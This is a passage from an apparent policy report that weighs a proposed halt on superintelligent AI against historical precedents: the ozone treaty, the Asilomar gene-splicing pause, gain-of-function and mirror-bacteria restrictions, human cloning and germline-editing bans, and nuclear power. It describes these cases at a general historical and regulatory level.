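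So governments can agree on a ban before a substitute is ready, but companies need a good idea of what the substitute will be. Where none appeared, governments made exceptions. They let drug companies keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that aircraft still carry halon 1301, a banned fire-fighting chemical, because there is no effective alternative.

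Some halt proposals would keep narrower AI as a substitute, as HFC-134a was for CFCs. MIRI would leave applications such as medical diagnosis alone and let people keep using existing models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build "tool AI", which does particular jobs under human control, instead of general systems that act on their own. A good example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helped win its makers a Nobel Prize. Researchers estimate that training it took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the level at which MIRI would require approval.

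Narrow systems could therefore preserve some of the scientific and medical benefits people hope for from AI, but they are a much less complete substitute than the new refrigerants were. Families could not tell which gas was in a new refrigerator, whereas the customers and investors of the leading AI companies are paying largely for one system that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer. A narrow system does not offer that, and no substitute could provide everything people hope to get from superintelligence without being superintelligent itself.

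The companies' interests also differ. DuPont could expect its skill in fluorine chemistry to help it sell the replacements. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on general models has no similar advantage in a field such as protein chemistry. A halt would let it keep selling its existing models without paying to train the next one, which might appeal to companies worried about costs, but rivals would probably catch up and push prices down.

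The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Narrow AI, as a substitute for general AI, could do something worse than replace one harm with another, because a system that only writes software or designs chips could still help someone build the general system that governments have banned.

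Military uses of AI are the hardest to replace. A diagnostic tool, for example, is no substitute for a system that can out-plan an enemy. Under a halt, governments would have to give up that advantage without getting anything comparable in return, which the Montreal Protocol did not require.

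## Moratoria called by scientists: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and mirror bacteria

The chemists who warned about CFCs had to persuade companies and governments to end production. In 1974 a group of biologists instead asked for a pause in their own research on recombinant DNA. Scientists have since called for similar pauses in research on flu viruses, in the editing of human embryos and, most recently, in work towards mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

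### The 1974 letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria, one that many other laboratories could copy.

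*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to join its eleven signatories in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give strains of bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter urged only caution for experiments with DNA from animals. Berg later told the DNA Learning Center that people called the letter a moratorium although it applied only to certain experiments.

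The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would delay worthwhile science. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. However, nobody was checking, and the Soviet weapons scientists who were trying to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the same decade were unlikely to report a breach.

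Time's *Doomsday* mentions an earlier attempt at such self-policing. In 1939, a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. The effort failed at first because Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris published anyway.

### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they and their universities could be sued if someone fell ill.

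After a seven-month pause, the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead with safeguards, strictest at the beginning (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). It considered a few experiments too dangerous for any laboratory then available.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to sealed cabinets behind airlocks (P4). For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The rules were binding only on scientists at institutions that received NIH money, though most companies said they would follow them.

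At least one leading laboratory broke the rules under competitive pressure. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and started again.

Meanwhile, scientists tested how dangerous gene splicing was. In one NIH experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice and found almost no infections. NIH began loosening the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. From 1982, diabetics could buy insulin made by bacteria. In its *Request for Comment* (August 2026), NIH proposed replacing the rules with a policy that would cover all biohazards but be less strict about low-risk research.

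### The flu pause and the funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed kind makes dangerous germs spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spread from person to person.

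After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year while governments worked on rules, and then declared it over. By then, both teams had published their results.

The American government imposed the next pause itself, after several accidents at federal laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible through the air in mammals, and asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural strains, and NIH could exempt work that public health urgently required. NIH identified 21 affected projects and then let 10 continue. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with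 case-by-case review, and the reviewers soon approved new flu experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

The pause applied only to US funding, so scientists elsewhere could continue with other money. The US also kept funding some research similar to the work it restricted. During these years, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology built hybrids of bat coronaviruses, partly with an NIH grant. NIH decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover the hybrids because it did not expect them to be more dangerous, a judgement that critics still dispute. The published hybrids were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have been its source, but people still argue over whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals.

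### The 2025 executive order

The argument over Covid-19 helped bring about a much broader American ban. In May 2025 President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that NIH later suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

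The permanent rules were due within four months but took almost fifteen. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers every germ, whereas earlier policies relied on lists. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as easier transmission, resistance to treatment or the return of an extinct pathogen. A new independent board will review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

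The policy does not stop most purely computational work or privately funded research. Stopping privately funded research would require a new law. Agencies were to publish detailed guidance by November 2026. The suspended projects have to wait until agencies finish the guidance and set up the reviews, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky experiments, told reporters that the policy might be too loose or too strict. Others object that it wrongly covers tuberculosis research, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,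 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. MIRI's proposed limits on AI research would raise the same problem, because officials would have to judge in advance which experiments might lead to more efficient training.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules and hope to use them as drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such mirror-image molecules.

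In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to recognise mirror-image ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. A mirror version of *E. coli* could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, which are common in nature and in animals' bodies. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not trust built-in safeguards, since somebody could engineer a weakened strain back to full strength.

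Several of the scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria were giving up their own hopes of building mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams that hoped to build them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Holders of that grant helped write the warning, as McCarty and Moorhouse note in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a co-author of the warning, told The New York Times (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". Most of the group had doubted the danger until they examined it.

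Scientists had time to object to mirror bacteria, because mirror life is probably at least ten years away. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimate that a concerted effort costing between $500 million and $1 billion might shorten that time, but they knew of nobody who was trying. They contrast this situation with 1946, when diplomats began discussing control of a bomb that the United States had already used.

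By late 2026 scientists and funders had made many statements but few binding rules:

- Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a declaration in February 2025 that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health.
- Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, refused that November to pay for work towards mirror organisms. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation has done the same.
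- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*.
- The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal money for it.
- An international group with several Chinese members was still drafting recommendations for governments in November, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

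Some scientists think the warning about mirror bacteria is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said in the BBC Science Focus article *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Researchers can test much of this with mirror molecules, without making anything alive, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such tests.

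Scientists disagree more about where to draw the line. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if the builders promised never to put it into a cell. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help others create mirror life.

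### What made researchers comply

MIRI cites Asilomar as a precedent for restricting research. Advocates of a halt can fairly say that in 1974 scientists in many countries gave up experiments they wanted to do, although no law required it and no one had yet shown that the danger was real. But the pause covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, and the scientists expected it to be temporary.

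Critics answer that gene splicing was a small field, and the later cases support them. Thirty-nine people could stop nearly all the disputed flu research, and by 2024 hardly anyone was working towards mirror bacteria. The people asking for these pauses were the ones who would have to stop. In March 2023, a similar letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Few of the signatories controlled a large training run, and one of the best known, Elon Musk, had just founded an AI company.

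The critics are also right that AI is funded differently. American officials could enforce the 2014 pause and the 2025 ban by withholding grants, but neither applied to privately funded work. In 1974 almost no private money depended on gene splicing, although Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method during the pause, and the patent eventually earned Stanford and the University of California a fortune. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Investors would have opposed a pause called five years later. The leading AI companies do not depend on grants, so a government would have to restrain them by law.

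The critics' last point, that scientists were soon free to resume, is true of gene-splicing and flu research but not of mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues set no end date and want the restraint to last unless strong evidence shows that mirror life is safe. Their position is much closer to what MIRI wants for superintelligence, and it shows that researchers will sometimes give up a goal indefinitely because of a theoretical danger.

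Biologists can give up making mirror bacteria and still keep nearly all the benefits of the research. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. Agreement has been weakest over the mirror ribosome, which is useful in itself but also a step towards mirror bacteria. Most advances in general AI are likewise both useful in themselves and a step towards something dangerous.

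## Limits on human cloning and germline editing

Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so people lose little today by giving them up. Scientists could probably already clone a human, though perhaps with poor results, and one scientist has made babies with edited genes. Nearly everyone else has held back for decades, although no worldwide treaty forbids either practice. Advocates of limits on AI find this encouraging. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) lists human cloning and germline engineering first among the technologies that humanity could have pursued but chose not to.

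### Dolly and the first bans

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. A pulse of electricity starts the egg dividing, and a surrogate mother carries the embryo. In February 1997 Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had used this method to make Dolly, a lamb with the DNA of a six-year-old ewe. Most biologists had doubted that a specialised adult cell could produce a whole new mammal.

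Governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. About two dozen states have ratified it. The British government believed that its 1990 law on embryos already banned cloning, until a court ruled in November 2001 that the law did not cover nuclear transfer. Parliament passed a ban less than three weeks later, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

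The United States still has no federal law against cloning people. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission, and some states have their own bans.

### Why the UN treaty failed

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty on human cloning in 2001. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, all UN members agreed that nobody should produce cloned babies. They disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and take stem cells from it without ever implanting it in a womb. Britain allowed this and hoped it would lead to new treatments. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted to ban it too. They objected to creating embryos in order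 to destroy them, and argued that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could stop a doctor from implanting one.

Both sides wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on a treaty limited to that. In 1963 the nuclear powers had saved the test ban by leaving out underground tests, but opponents of research cloning thought a treaty that left it out would amount to approving it. By the end of 2004 the negotiators had given up on a treaty and were drafting a nonbinding declaration.

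The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read that wording as either including or excluding research cloning. The UN's legal committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005). Another 36 countries were absent (Scoop, *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*). Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the declaration, although almost all of them opposed reproductive cloning.

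An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Many governments might agree that nobody should build a superintelligence, but MIRI's plan also restricts research and large training runs that have other uses. A government that wanted to keep those other uses could vote against the whole plan.

The failure at the UN made little practical difference to cloning, because each country could pass its own law and set its own rules on research cloning. National laws were enough because a weak law in one country would not endanger others.

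### Why no cloned human is known

Some people tried to clone humans, or said they did. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Panos Zavos, a fertility doctor working in the United States, said in 2009 that he had put cloned embryos into four women but that no lasting pregnancy resulted. Laws probably did not stop these people, since they could choose countries that had not banned cloning.

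Cloning's high failure rate is a better explanation. Most attempts to clone animals fail, and monkeys, the closest test for humans, were especially difficult to clone. Scientists in Shanghai produced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in late 2017.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, born 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
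| Macaques from a foetus's cells, 2017 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Macaques from an adult's cells, 2017 | 181 | 42 | 0 (two died soon after birth) |
| Rhesus monkey with a substitute placenta, born 2020 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The two macaque experiments together used 260 embryos and 63 surrogates to produce two healthy animals, a success rate of under 1%. Most of the pregnancies ended in miscarriage. A doctor who did no better with people would need 63 women willing to carry the embryos and at least 260 eggs, and a woman having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually provides only 10 to 20. None of the macaques cloned from adult cells survived, and copying a living person requires adult cells. No respectable clinic would attempt this, and it would be hard to do in secret.

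The cloned rhesus monkey suggests that the success rate can improve. Researchers replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo, although one birth is too few to give a reliable rate. In 2013 a team in Oregon also made cloned human embryos that grew far enough to yield stem cells. The high failure rate has discouraged attempts to clone humans, but it is also partly a result of that restraint, since a well-funded programme might have solved the remaining problems by now.

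Disgust helps explain why nobody funded such a programme. In Gallup's polls since 2001, more than three quarters of Americans have called human cloning morally wrong. But disgust can fade quickly when many people want what a technology offers. In the early 1970s Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund work on IVF, and the journal of the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on it. Opposition weakened after a healthy baby was born through IVF in 1978, because millions of couples needed help to have children. Hardly anyone needs a clone, because couples who cannot conceive can use IVF or donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person.

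People have refrained from cloning humans mostly because few want it and the procedure has a high failure rate. Laws helped mainly by keeping competent laboratories and clinics out of the field.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child born from them carries the change in most or all cells and can pass it on. Doctors already edit patients' genes, for example to treat sickle cell disease, but those changes are not meant to reach the patients' children.

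The usual tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which scientists turned into a gene editor in 2012. A guide molecule leads a protein to a chosen place in the DNA, where the protein cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair towards the sequence they want. In embryos the repair often goes wrong. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to correct a gene that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost an entire chromosome.

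Gene editing may also change some cells of an embryo and miss others, which produces a mosaic. A clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it may miss errors in the rest.

Many laws against inheritable genetic changes are older than CRISPR. A 1997 European convention, ratified by about 30 states, forbids interventions meant to alter the genes of a person's descendants. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and three colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that 70 of those countries had clear policies against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none of the 96 allowed it.

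Countries differ much more over editing embryos only for research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that, in the same survey, 11 countries allow it, 23 prohibit it (some with exceptions), and 56 have no policy. National laws can accommodate this kind of disagreement, which caused the cloning treaty to fail.

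The bans vary in legal strength. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites an older survey of 39 countries in which 25 had bans in law and four, including China, India and Japan, had only guidelines. In the United States, a passage of about 100 words stops the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has added the passage to its annual spending bills for about a decade and could end the ban by leaving it out.

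### The He Jiankui case

China's reliance on guidelines mattered in 2018, when the first gene-edited babies were born there. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, had recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who naturally lack a working CCR5 gene are highly resistant to the virus. But clinics could already prevent an infected father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the babies did not need editing to be born without the virus.

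Twin girls were born in autumn 2018, and a third child the next year. The edits created new changes that nobody had studied, rather than reproducing the natural mutation, and one twin appears to have kept a working copy of the gene. In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, He Jiankui claimed that all three were "healthy, beautiful babies", but Zimmer (2026) reports in the same newspaper that nobody independent has examined them.

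A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* exposed He Jiankui's experiment before the authorities discovered it. His team had used forged ethics documents and entered the trial in a public registry only after the twins' birth. The journalist found the entry and published the story on 25 November, just before a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong where He Jiankui was due to speak. Several American scientists had already known about his plans or the pregnancy. Some had tried to dissuade him, but none went public, and no international body existed to receive a report. MIRI's plan depends partly on researchers reporting secret AI projects, which they may not do unless they know whom to tell and are protected when they do.

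He Jiankui also wanted recognition. He had hired a publicist and made videos about the babies. A doctor who wanted only to help a client might have told nobody, and an edited child looks like any other, so other edited children may exist.

After global condemnation, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, since no criminal law covered embryo editing itself. China then passed such a law, and since March 2021 people who implant edited or cloned human embryos have risked up to seven years in prison.

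China's response to the first gene-edited babies is a useful counterexample to the claim that it will always exploit other countries' restraint. In 2015, when a Chinese laboratory first edited human embryos, using ones that could not develop, many Western scientists thought China's rules were too lax. But after He Jiankui announced the births of the gene-edited babies in 2018, China jailed him instead of defending his work. However, it gave up no obvious military or economic advantage by doing so.

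### Scientists avoid the word moratorium

In 2015, the organisers of the first international summit on gene editing said that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. They did not call this a moratorium. Their chairman, the biologist David Baltimore, had helped call the pause that led to Asilomar, but he thought firm rules were unwise while the science was changing so quickly.

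He Jiankui's announcement did not change the approach of the Hong Kong summit's organisers. In their closing statement, they called the risks too great for trials but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. Critics thought this an odd response to an experiment that had ignored every existing standard.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and 15 others proposed a formal moratorium in *Nature*. Governments would promise not to allow edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each could then decide for itself, provided it gave notice and consulted the public. The American and British science academies instead set up a commission, which in 2020 described the conditions under which the first uses might go ahead. In 2021 the main society for stem cell research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited"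 category to "currently not permitted", as Zou and colleagues note.

Almost everyone involved agreed that nobody should make edited babies yet, so the argument was partly about wording, but the wording affects how the restraint ends. Under the academies' approach, scientists who meet the technical conditions have a good case for starting. The 2019 proposal would have given governments a set time to decide whether they wanted the technology at all. If an AI halt had a purely technical end condition, companies would have an incentive to announce that they had met it.

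Three professional societies went further in May 2025 and asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their reasons, including safety, the lack of public agreement and the absence of any "compelling medical need". They also want to deny researchers who go ahead money and academic credit, and restrict their access to equipment and materials. The societies represent developers of gene therapies for living patients, so they have an interest in protecting that field's reputation and are not giving up a product of their own. No government has adopted the moratorium as such.

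### The companies

By the time of that call, several entrepreneurs planned to edit embryos commercially. In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company Manhattan Project, named after the American atomic bomb programme. NPR described it as the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. In September 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin was testing its methods on cells.

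A second company, Preventive, has backing from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering work abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that Preventive denied working towards a baby and said it was doing only pre-clinical research. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, advertises the prospect of taller and smarter children. One of its founders has talked about running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

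Doctors have already got around a national ban by going abroad. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a little DNA of their own. American rules blocked the treatment, so his team transferred the embryo in Mexico. Britain had legalised the same kind of procedure under licence in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from it. A government can evidently relax a ban on inheritable changes for a narrow purpose and keep the rest of it.

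According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as another way around the rules. Nobody has tested in court whether these laws cover embryos.

The science has also improved. In June 2026 Egli's team reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to alter two genes in human embryos. They found none of the extensive damage they had seen in 2020, but some embryos were still mosaics. The study appeared in *Nature* in September, and its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said many safety questions remained before clinical use could be considered, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). Nucleus Genomics, a company that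 tests embryos for IVF patients, is helping to pay for the next stage. A ban on public funding restricts research less when private companies will fund it, as was also the case in the early years of gene splicing.

Patents offer an unusual way to restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute, an American research centre that licenses base editing, told Undark that its licences forbid using its CRISPR tools to modify the human germline. These terms bind a company in Boston or London, but would be hard to enforce against a clinic in a country with weak patent courts.

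By late 2026 no country was known to have legalised edited babies, and nobody had reported any more since He Jiankui's three. The companies are too new to prove much. One speaker at a 2025 meeting of embryo-editing enthusiasts in Berkeley thought a well-funded team working abroad could implant an edited embryo within 12 to 24 months, while the three societies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

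### How much anyone gave up

Advocates of an AI halt are right that the limits on human cloning and germline editing show real restraint. Scientists in dozens of countries have had the basic tools since the early 2010s, and using them could permanently end some inherited diseases in a family. National criminal law, medical licensing and the disapproval of colleagues have been almost enough to hold scientists back, without a world police force or a treaty that binds every country.

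But the medical gains from editing are much smaller than they sound. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and a healthy one implanted. Couples need editing to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents only when every embryo would inherit the disease, which is very rare. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. There may be about 200 couples in India who are certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all have sickle cell disease. Embryo testing is therefore a much better substitute for editing than narrow AI would be for general AI.

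Enhancement could attract far more customers. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur who spoke at the Berkeley meeting, said there was "not really any benefit" in editing for disease and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. But hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, and Egli guesses that scientists could safely combine perhaps only three to five edits in one embryo. If that limit disappeared, the restraint would face its first serious test. Fear of AI is one motive for breaking it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the meeting, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation could prevent it.

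Even if genetic enhancement worked, a government would have little reason to race to develop it. Edited children would take about twenty years to grow up and could then emigrate. Rivals would have plenty of time to see the results and copy them. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a new model the day its training ends and run many copies of it at once.

A breach of the limits on germline editing also does much less harm than a breach of an AI halt could. He Jiankui exposed three children to risks they could not consent to, and they may pass the changes to their own children. The loss of CCR5 seems to make some infections, such as West Nile virus, more dangerous. This could be very serious for the families, but three people cannot noticeably alter the genes of eight billion, and doctors could offer to test the next generation's embryos. The authorities had time to discover the breach, jail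 the people responsible and change the law. MIRI does not expect a similar second chance after a breach involving superintelligence.

A breach that goes well may be the greater danger to the norm. If a company announced the birth of a healthy child whose parents could not have had one any other way, many people would ask why the procedure was still a crime, much as people questioned the objections to IVF after the first IVF birth in 1978.

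## Profitable technologies held back by regulation and public opposition

Few couples need germline editing to have a healthy child, so banning it costs little money. Governments have also held back technologies with much larger markets, such as nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners. These cases matter for AI because many people assume that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Grace (2022) disputed that assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are weaker than commonly thought.

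### The AI Impacts study

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the small AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones and answered a standard set of questions about each. Because they were looking for restraint, their cases show that it can happen but not how often it does.

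Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three cases. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and each covers a factor of ten.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main cause, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
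| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, protests that spread, memorable accidents |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but not for delay |

### Nuclear power

France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighbouring Italy gave it up. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay as other countries with bans on nuclear power.

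Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. After the accident, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months, then decided to close all its reactors. The last three shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an economic study of the first closures, which found that they added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity and $1.8 billion in climate damage. The study also found that the closures caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, because coal replaced some of the lost power. The benefits to Germans, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were about $0.2 billion a year.

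The United States never banned nuclear power. In 1973 its Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. No American company began building a reactor between 1978 and 2013. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames increasingly strict rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, especially those that forced builders to change half-finished plants.

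To estimate what this cost the country, Heninger supposed that better rules would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it replaced coal for a fifth of American supply:

4 billion MWh a year × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

Replacing coal with nuclear power would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. But Heninger found that replacing natural gas with nuclear power would save almost no money directly, and gas has become the country's main source of electricity. A power company that chose gas over nuclear therefore gave up little money of its own.

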